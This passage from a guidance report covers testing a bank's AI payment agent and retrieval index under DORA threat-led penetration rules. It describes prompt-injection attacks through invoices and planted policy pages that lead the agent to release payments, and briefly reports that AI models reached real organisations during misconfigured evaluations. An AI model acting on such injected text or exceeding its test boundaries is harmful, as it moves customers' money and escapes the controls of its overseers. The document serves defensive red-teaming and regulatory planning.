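Using every scenario to test AI would be a mistake. The three flags above would cover the three kinds of harm that the scenarios must include, but they all concern one part of one function, and the ECB wants the selection to cover functions in both breadth and depth. A scenario can have several flags, so one can include attacks on both the agent and the SWIFT gateway.

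### Whether the testers have the skills

Article 7 does not list AI among the skills external testers need, but its list is a minimum. The ECB adds that testers should ensure and document that their team's competencies match the scope. For example, a team should preferably have experience with Linux or mainframes if most of the systems run on them. By the same logic, if the scope document lists "agent orchestration with memory" rather than just "case management system", the control team has grounds to ask which testers have attacked an agent before.

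People with that experience may lack the years of penetration testing and red teaming that Article 7 requires of the manager and two other testers. A machine learning specialist could presumably join as a fourth member, since the other three would already satisfy the requirement. In exceptional circumstances, Article 7(2) lets a bank hire a team that doesn't qualify, provided that it takes measures against the added risk and records them. The European Commission intends this exception for banks that can show that no qualified provider is available, so it isn't meant as a way to save money.

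Banks that use internal testers need to plan earlier. Under Article 15, every internal tester must have worked for the bank, or for its group's internal IT company, for the previous twelve months. A bank that receives its notification in January can't hire an AI specialist in March and put them on an internal team that starts work in October. It could add an outside specialist instead, and the test would still count as using internal testers.

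Conventional testers can learn much of this. Cunningham and Dotter describe scripts for practising prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, in which the user can choose the model. MITRE plans to publish the code and connect it to Caldera, its software for simulating attacks. Testers who practise this way learn how models respond, but they will still have to learn how this bank releases a payment. When choosing between testing teams, a control team could ask for a redacted report of an earlier attack in which injected text changed something outside the model, and should check that the report gives the number of attempts.

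### What a few failed attempts prove

Suppose the invoice attack works one time in twenty, and the result of one attempt doesn't affect the chances of the next. Each attempt fails with probability 0.95, so *n* attempts all fail with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1 per cent for 58 attempts and 4.8 per cent for 59. The testers therefore need 59 attempts for at least a 95 per cent chance of one or more successes.

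Now suppose they make 60 attempts and all of them fail. The true success rate could still be above zero. To find a sensible upper limit, the testers look for the rate *p* at which 60 failures in a row would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

If the attack worked more than 4.9 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one success in 60 attempts would have been above 95 per cent. Statisticians call 4.9 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer, here 5 per cent.

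| Attempts | Chance of at least one success if the true rate is 5% | Upper bound on the rate if all attempts fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 45% |
| 12 | 46% | 22% |
| 30 | 79% | 9.5% |
| 60 | 95% | 4.9% |
| 300 | Almost 100% | 1.0% |

A covert test will usually be near the top of this table. At an average of one week per row, the testers have five working days for the agent. Each attempt needs a believable payment that the fraud model holds, a matching story and a new invoice. Sixty such invoices in a week would also alert the fraud department and end the covert part of the exercise. With one attempt a day, the testers have a 23 per cent chance of finding a weakness that works one time in twenty. If all five attempts fail, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as 45 per cent.

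Criminals can be more patient, spreading their attempts over many customers and a whole year. At a success rate of 5 per cent, an attempt to steal €18,000 yields €900 on average, less the cost of taking over an account. A rate that looks reassuring in a test report may therefore still attract them.

The calculation can also mislead if attempts are not independent. An average success rate of 5 per cent could mean every wording works one time in twenty, or one wording in twenty works every time. In the second case, a tester who picks a wording at random and sends it 59 times has a 5 per cent chance of success, rather than the calculated 95. Testers should therefore vary the wording, and report both the number of different versions they tried and the total number of attempts.

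A capable attacker also learns from failure. Suppose the first attempt has a 1 per cent chance of working and the attacker learns enough from each failure to double the chance of the next. The chance of succeeding within six attempts is then about 51 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for someone who learns nothing. AutoHijacker, the automated attack that keeps a memory of what worked on earlier tasks, is designed to learn in this way. An upper bound from 60 fixed attempts applies only to the success rate of the attack that the testers repeated, not to that of an attacker who learns.

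The bank can learn from repeated attempts too, and may block a sender after the third strange invoice. The provider may also replace the model halfway through the series. The testers' report should therefore list the attempts in order, with the date, wording and model version of each, instead of giving only a percentage.

### What dedicated AI red teaming can add

In dedicated AI red teaming, specialists attack an AI system directly, usually with help from the people who built it and often on a separate copy. They can easily make sixty attempts because they don't have to keep them secret. LevelBlue sells two versions. In the first, testers start from the system's architecture and examine each component for weaknesses, using lists such as OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications. In the second, they start from an attacker's goal and chain several weaknesses together to reach it, drawing on ATLAS,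 OWASP's list and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

OWASP's list can remind testers of a type of weakness they might otherwise miss, and NIST's framework helps an organisation decide which risks deserve attention. Neither measures how often the invoice attack works on a bank's own agent. LevelBlue similarly says that "checklist testing" covers the known categories but can miss ways a particular business could fail. The company has a commercial interest in this claim, but the held-payments example supports it. A checklist would include prompt injection, but the tester would still have to discover that payments below €20,000 need no employee involvement.

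LevelBlue's second version sounds much like a TLPT, and includes intelligence about attackers and a check of what the defenders notice. The main difference is that an AI red team starts from the particular AI system it was hired to attack, so it can't show whether criminals would choose that system over an easier target in the same bank. TLPT testers may find that they can steal the €18,000 without using the agent, through a helpdesk employee who resets passwords without checking who is calling. They can also show whether approvers and defenders stop an attack they don't expect, but they are much less able to say how often the attack works.

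The two kinds of test are therefore most useful in sequence. LevelBlue suggests starting with the architecture-led test, so that the bank can fix basic weaknesses before the simulated attack. If that test shows that 9 of 60 mismatched invoices got a payment released, the TLPT testers know that the attack is worth one of their five days and which wordings to try first. The intelligence provider can also cite the result, because MITRE classes an attack as "demonstrated" if it has succeeded in a red team exercise on a realistic system.

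The control team has to check that the earlier result still applies. If the AI red team worked on a copy with an older model, an empty memory and no approval screen, it tested a different system. The control team also needs to ensure that the timing of the AI red team exercise does not reveal the TLPT. If the bank runs these exercises every year, nobody will connect the latest one with a TLPT, but a sudden request for 60 forged invoices a month before the attack might give the test away. The blue team may also have learnt to recognise the earlier invoices, in which case the TLPT should use new ones.

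Information can flow in the other direction after the covert phase, when testers and defenders hold their joint exercise. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) lists alternative scenarios and proofs of concept among the possible topics. If five invoices failed in the covert phase, the testers can now send sixty. They can also repeat the attack without the employee approval step, to learn whether the model or the employee stopped it.

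Testers can also check a repair by repeating the attack. Suppose 9 of 60 invoices succeeded, the bank rewrites the agent's instructions, and the next 60 all fail. The repair has clearly helped, but the attack may still work up to 4.9 per cent of the time, and more often for someone who studies the new instructions. If the bank instead uses the payment engine to block the agent from releasing payments to new payees, the testers need to check only that the engine rejects such an order, regardless of the model's input.

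## Testing live AI components and those run by outside providers

Once the agent, the vector index and the hosted language model are in the scope document, the bank may have to let testers attack them while they are serving real customers. It has to assess the risks beforehand, be able to stop the attack at any moment, and remove everything the testers leave behind. The TLPT regulation's clean-up rules mostly concern malware and stolen passwords, but testers may also plant a false policy page, and copies of it can survive in places that no malware scanner checks.

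### Risks to assess before the attack

In Article 5, the European Commission requires the control team to consider six kinds of risk: outsiders' access to sensitive information, failure to qualify for the attestation, escalation into a crisis, damage by the testers, damage by the blue team, and incomplete restoration. The control team must discuss its assessment with the test managers before the testing phase, and revise it if the authority finds the safeguards inadequate.

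The damage a blue team can do is easy to underestimate. Suppose the held-payments agent handles 400 cases a day, and a security analyst switches it off after spotting a strange invoice. If each case takes an employee ten minutes, the bank needs more than eight people to cover about 67 hours of extra work a day. The control team has to contain this kind of escalation, so it should know in advance who can switch the agent off and how to get it running again without explaining why.

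Article 7 also bans "uncontrolled modification" of the bank's information and systems. A page planted in the policy repository modifies the bank's information, so the control team should agree on its exact text, location and removal date. The same article forbids testers from intentionally compromising the continuity of a critical function. They may hold up marked test payments to reach an availability flag, but may not deliberately stop real ones.

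### Limits that software enforces

A test plan can require that a planted passage affect only test cases, but a real customer's email with similar wording could still cause the system to retrieve it. The bank can prevent this by marking planted passages and having the index return them only for cases opened from test accounts.

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Those evaluations tested models, but a TLPT of a bank could fail in the same way. If testers use their own AI agents, or if an injected instruction sends the bank's agent to an outside address, a written boundary can stop an agent only if the network, accounts and permissions enforce it.

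| Possible harm | Limit | Where to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| A planted passage reaches a real customer's case | Only test accounts can retrieve marked passages | Vector index |
| The agent pays an outsider | The test account can pay only accounts the bank controls | Payment engine |
| The testers move too much money | The test account never holds more than €18,000 | The account's balance |
| Test requests crowd out real ones | No more than 30 model requests a minute | Gateway to the model |
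| Data leaves the bank | The testers' tools can connect only to approved addresses | Network |
| The attack continues too long | The test accounts expire on an agreed date | Account settings |

The request limit matters because customers and testers share the bank's allowance from the model provider. If the provider accepts 600 requests a minute and customers use 540 at the busiest time, 60 are left for testers. A planted document that makes the agent repeat a step could use those up within a minute. The limit therefore has to cover the agent's retries on test cases as well as the testers' own messages.

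Some of these limits could reveal the test. Adding a rule to the payment engine requires help from the payments department, whereas a low balance in an ordinary account attracts no attention. A limit can also spoil the result if it changes the control under attack. For example, testers can't find out whether the access filter protects customers' files if the filter has a special rule for test cases. They can instead use the random code from the confidentiality flag, which harms no customer if it leaks.

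The control team also needs to check whether any tool the agent can call could take an irreversible action. The bank can return a payment between two of its own accounts but can't unsend an email to a real supplier. A marked payment that looks like fraud might lead the bank to file a report with the authorities. Before the first payment, the control team should agree with its lawyers and the test managers on how to handle this.

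The regulation requires "scope and date kill switches", which for malware usually means code that does not run on the wrong machine or after a set date. A planted sentence contains no code, so the switch has to be elsewhere, such as in the index or the test accounts. Revoking the agent's token would stop an attack that works through the agent, but it would also stop real customers' payments.

Under Article 11(10), the control team lead can suspend the test in exceptional circumstances if it threatens data, assets or services. If the test can't otherwise continue, the authority can approve a limited exercise in which testers and defenders work together, and this time counts towards the twelve weeks. For example, if the agent started acting on injected text in real cases, the lead could suspend the covert attack and, with the authority's approval, the two teams could examine the agent's behaviour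 together under closer control.

### Removing what the testers leave behind

Article 7 requires testers to delete stolen credentials securely, tell the bank which accounts they compromised, shut down their remote-control channels and remove backdoors. If the control team gave the testers the agent's token, the bank also has to revoke it and issue a new one, preferably at a quiet time, because any other copy would still work after the testers delete theirs.

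Test documents are harder to remove because the bank's own software copies them. By the end of the test, the invoice from the earlier example may be in the case file and the vector index, the agent may have saved a note about the payee, and a cache may hold an answer based on the invoice.

The bank should first remove or block the invoice in the case file, then delete the passage and its embedding from the index, and then clear the cache. If the invoice stays in the case file, the ingestion job may restore the passage the same night. The bank also has to search for the agent's notes by case number and time as well as by test reference, because the model may have written "this payee collects debts for the supplier" without the reference.

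To check the result, the control team can repeat the question that used to retrieve the planted passage and look at the retrieval log, then do both again after the next nightly job.

Restoring a backup can bring test content back long after the test. The European Commission requires procedures for future restoration from backups that may contain "malware or tools installed during the test". A planted false policy page is arguably neither, but it falls within the general risk of incomplete restoration in Article 5. The bank should keep a list of planted documents for as long as it keeps backups from the test period, and delete any that reappear after a restoration.

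The control team has to keep marked payments out of the fraud model's training data during the test. The bank retrains the model every month, so twelve weeks of testing will normally include two or three retrainings. If marked payments are included, the model may learn that payments of this kind are normal. Deleting the records afterwards doesn't change weights already trained on them, so the bank would have to retrain from clean data or return to an earlier version. If the bank fine-tunes the language model on closed cases, it must exclude the test cases there too.

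Copies of the test data remain outside the bank. The model provider may retain requests, and the contract should specify for how long and whether the provider may train on them. The testers will have screenshots, exported files and a collection of prompts that successfully attack the agent. DORA's Article 27(3), which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, requires contracts with external testers to ensure that handling test data, including destroying it, creates no risk for the bank.

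### What a replica can and cannot show

DORA requires a TLPT to take place on live production systems, so attacking a replica of the agent doesn't satisfy the requirement by itself. A replica is still the right place for attacks that the bank can't limit or reverse, such as poisoning training examples, loading a malicious model file or flooding the agent with requests.

A replica is adequate if the result depends only on parts that the bank has copied exactly. If a malicious file runs code in the replica, it will probably do so in production too, as long as both use the same loading software and settings. A replica gives much weaker evidence about anything that builds up through use. It may lack the agent's notes from last year, a permission that somebody granted in a hurry, or a change that one of 140 editors made to a page yesterday. It also cannot show whether a busy employee would question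 a payment, or whether the blue team would notice the attack.

Testing on a replica can still disrupt the live service if an outside provider hosts the model. The bank can copy its orchestration layer and index, but the replica and the live system usually send their requests to the same provider. A flood of requests from the replica could use up the allowance that real customers depend on, unless the replica has its own. A replica filled with real customer files also gives attackers another place to steal them from.

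As a middle option between a full replica and an unrestricted live attack, the bank can put planted documents in a separate part of the live index. Only test cases search that part, and they search the ordinary documents as well. The planted passage then competes with the real policy, and the live agent, payment engine and staff deal with the result. This doesn't show whether an attacker could have got the passage into the index. The testers have to demonstrate that separately, for example by getting an attachment with harmless text through the ingestion job.

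### Where the bank's authority ends

A bank can authorise attacks on the systems it controls, but not on those of a provider that also serves other customers. The scope of a test on a hosted model therefore has to separate the parts of the service the bank controls from those the provider controls.

| Part | Who controls it | What testers need |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, orchestration and documents, on the bank's own servers | The bank | Approval in the test plan |
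| The agent's permissions and the bank's connectors | The bank | Approval in the test plan |
| Settings of the bank's account, such as its content filter | The bank, within the provider's options | Approval, and a check of the contract |
| The model's answers to requests from the bank's account | Both | Approval, and preferably the provider's written consent |
| The provider's servers, weights and staff | The provider | The provider's participation |
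| Other customers' data | Those customers and the provider | Nothing the bank can grant |

The invoice attack stays within the first four rows because nobody attacks the provider's computers. The provider's consent is still useful, because usage policies for hosted models have commonly prohibited customers from bypassing a model's safeguards without permission. A sentence hidden in an invoice targets the bank's instructions rather than the provider's safeguards, but automated monitoring may not distinguish the two. If the provider suspended the bank's account, work on every real case would stop.

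Providers' policies change, and a large bank may have negotiated its own terms, so the control team should rely on the signed contract and a dated copy of the policy. It should also ask for written consent that states the techniques, account and period covered. A cloud company's general permission for customers to test their own servers may not cover a model the company hosts.

The test can stay secret after the provider consents to it. One trusted person at the provider could join the control team and prevent a suspension, without the provider's security staff knowing about the test.

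### Provider participation and pooled tests

If an outside provider is in the scope of a threat-led penetration test, Article 26(3) of DORA requires the bank to take the necessary measures to ensure that the provider takes part. The bank remains fully responsible for compliance. According to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA*, a legal commentary, contracts for ICT services that support a critical or important function must require the provider to take part in these tests. If a provider refuses, the bank may have signed an inadequate contract or never classed the model as supporting such a function.

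The duty is harder to enforce for a model inside a purchased product, because the vendor would need its own agreement with the model provider before it could promise that provider's cooperation.

Article 26(4) also allows a pooled test when, according to Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*, the provider's participation would probably harm the quality or security of its services to customers outside DORA, or the confidentiality of their data. The bank and the provider can then agree in writing that the provider will hire an external tester directly, for a test that covers several financial entities and is directed by one of them.

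A large model provider could probably meet this condition for an attack on its shared servers, since many of its customers are outside finance. It would have more trouble doing so for a test that sends ten marked invoices through one bank's account.

A pooled test saves the provider from undergoing a separate simulated attack for each bank. But each bank's control team must still assess its own risks, and the designated entity must also assess the risks of involving several institutions. The test also can't show how safely each bank uses the model. Two banks might share a provider, and only one might let its agent release payments without an employee's involvement. The pooled test could check whether an outsider can reach the model's servers, but each bank would still need to test its own prompts, documents and permissions.

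### Whether model providers count as critical

DORA lets the three European Supervisory Authorities designate technology companies as critical to the financial sector and oversee them directly. The authorities published their first list on 18 November 2025, using data from financial entities' contract registers (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). It includes 19 companies, among them Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no specialist AI company such as Anthropic or OpenAI (CNA, *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*, 2 December 2026).

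Marc Andries, the joint oversight director for DORA, told Reuters that AI companies were interested in joining the list of designated providers and would probably meet the criteria in future, but he gave no timetable. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that the regulators announced no designation at that day's conference in Paris. Under DORA (EUR-Lex), a company can also apply to join the list and must receive a decision within six months.

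Designating a provider would not give a bank permission to attack it in a TLPT. It would let the lead overseer, one of the three authorities, demand information, carry out inspections and make recommendations, including on how the provider tests its systems. A provider that withholds information risks daily penalties of up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. A bank can't leave a provider's model out of a test just because the provider hasn't been designated.

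The list can also mislead a bank that buys a model through a designated cloud company, because the model's developer may not be under direct oversight. Business Quarter notes that institutions have to consider their dependence on the developer even when they deal with an intermediary.

The ESAs have questioned relevant designated providers about risks from frontier AI and expect their 2027 examinations to cover these threats. The results could help a control team if the authorities share them, though an examination of a provider won't cover how a particular bank has connected its agent.

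### When a component changes during the test

Twelve weeks is long enough for the provider to replace the language model, for the bank to retrain the fraud model twice and for a developer to connect the agent to a new tool. Freezing everything would make results easier to compare, but it would make the test less realistic, and the platform team would ask why it couldn't install an update.

Most changes don't require a freeze. If the scope document names components by role, it doesn't need to change when the same provider supplies a new version of the language model. The testers can record the date of the switch and repeat a few earlier attacks, including some that failed.

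A change that gives a component more authority needs more care. Suppose that in week five the platform team lets the agent update customers' contact details. An attacker could then redirect a security code to another phone, a risk the original assessment didn't consider. Article 11(6) allows the new tool to be added to the plan as long as the plan remains complete and the test effective. Before approving the addition, the control team lead and the test managers should ensure that the tool can change only test customers' details during any attack, and decide how to restore the original details.

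Changing providers is the hardest case. If the bank moves the agent to another company's model in week eight, getting consent may take longer than the remaining four weeks. Testers can continue testing the payment engine and the approval step, and the bank can postpone testing the new model's behaviour until the joint exercise after the covert phase or until a later test. Either way, Annex V requires the testers to report this and all other deviations from the plan.

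### Keeping an exclusion visible

A control team will sometimes have good reasons to leave a component out. Annex II of the TLPT regulation requires reasons for excluding a function, but it has no field for explaining why a system that supports an included function was left out. The summary report must explain both kinds of exclusion, but the authority receives it only after the test. The board could therefore approve a scope document without learning that someone had considered the model provider's servers and left them out.

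The bank can solve this by recording the exclusion in the scope document beside the function it affects. The hypothetical bank's entry might contain the following.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | The provider's shared servers for the hosted language model |
| Function affected | Held and disputed payments |
| Reason | An attack could disrupt other customers, and the provider hasn't agreed to one |
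| What the test still covers | The bank's prompts, documents and permissions, and the model's answers to the bank |
| Remaining risk | An intruder at the provider could read customers' text or change the model's answers |
| Responsible person | Head of the AI platform team |
| Review | At contract renewal, or earlier if a pooled test becomes possible |

The reason for leaving a component out of the test should describe an obstacle that somebody could check. A provider's security certificate doesn't explain why the bank's use of the model needs no test, and the claim that a tool is only advisory requires evidence about how often staff reject its mistakes.

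Article 11(6) doesn't require the management body to approve later changes, so the control team could exclude the vector index in week six of the test with only the test managers' agreement. The team must still keep the management body informed about the test's progress and risks, so it should report the exclusion and add it to the same list.

The attestation doesn't have to list individual systems, so it won't preserve this information. The bank should copy the entry into its risk register, where the next control team can find it three years later.

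### Whether inclusion is worth the cost

The ECB says institutions aren't expected to run these tests too often because of the cost and resources involved. Each AI component adds to both. Suppose that including the agent and the index costs the hypothetical bank €60,000 in testers' time, safeguards and clean-up. A fraud that released 50 payments of €18,000 would cost the bank €900,000. In financial terms alone, including them is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of such a fraud before the next test by more than 6.7 percentage points (60,000 divided by 900,000).

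Nobody can measure that chance precisely, but the calculation shows what affects the decision. If the payment engine stopped the agent after five such payments, the possible loss would fall to €90,000 and inclusion would have to lower the chance by 67 percentage points. The bank should probably install that limit first, whatever it decides about the test. The calculation leaves out fines, harm to customers and anything else the testers might discover.

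A three-year interval between tests is also far too long for a fraud model that changes every month. The ESAs suggest more frequent tests in the illustrative annex to their 2026 statement, because attackers using AI can exploit the gaps between scheduled checks. Regular AI red team exercises fit that advice better than a TLPT.

A head of payments who argues that a live attack on the agent risks more than it can reveal has a weak case when the attack comes through customers' documents. If ten marked invoices could cause serious disruption, so could ten invoices from a criminal, who wouldn't limit the attack or clean up afterwards. The case is much stronger for attacks that start with access few outsiders could get, such as replacing the fraud model's weights or rewriting an index that several departments share. Unless the bank can confine the effects of these attacks to test cases, it should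 run them on a replica and record that it didn't test them live.
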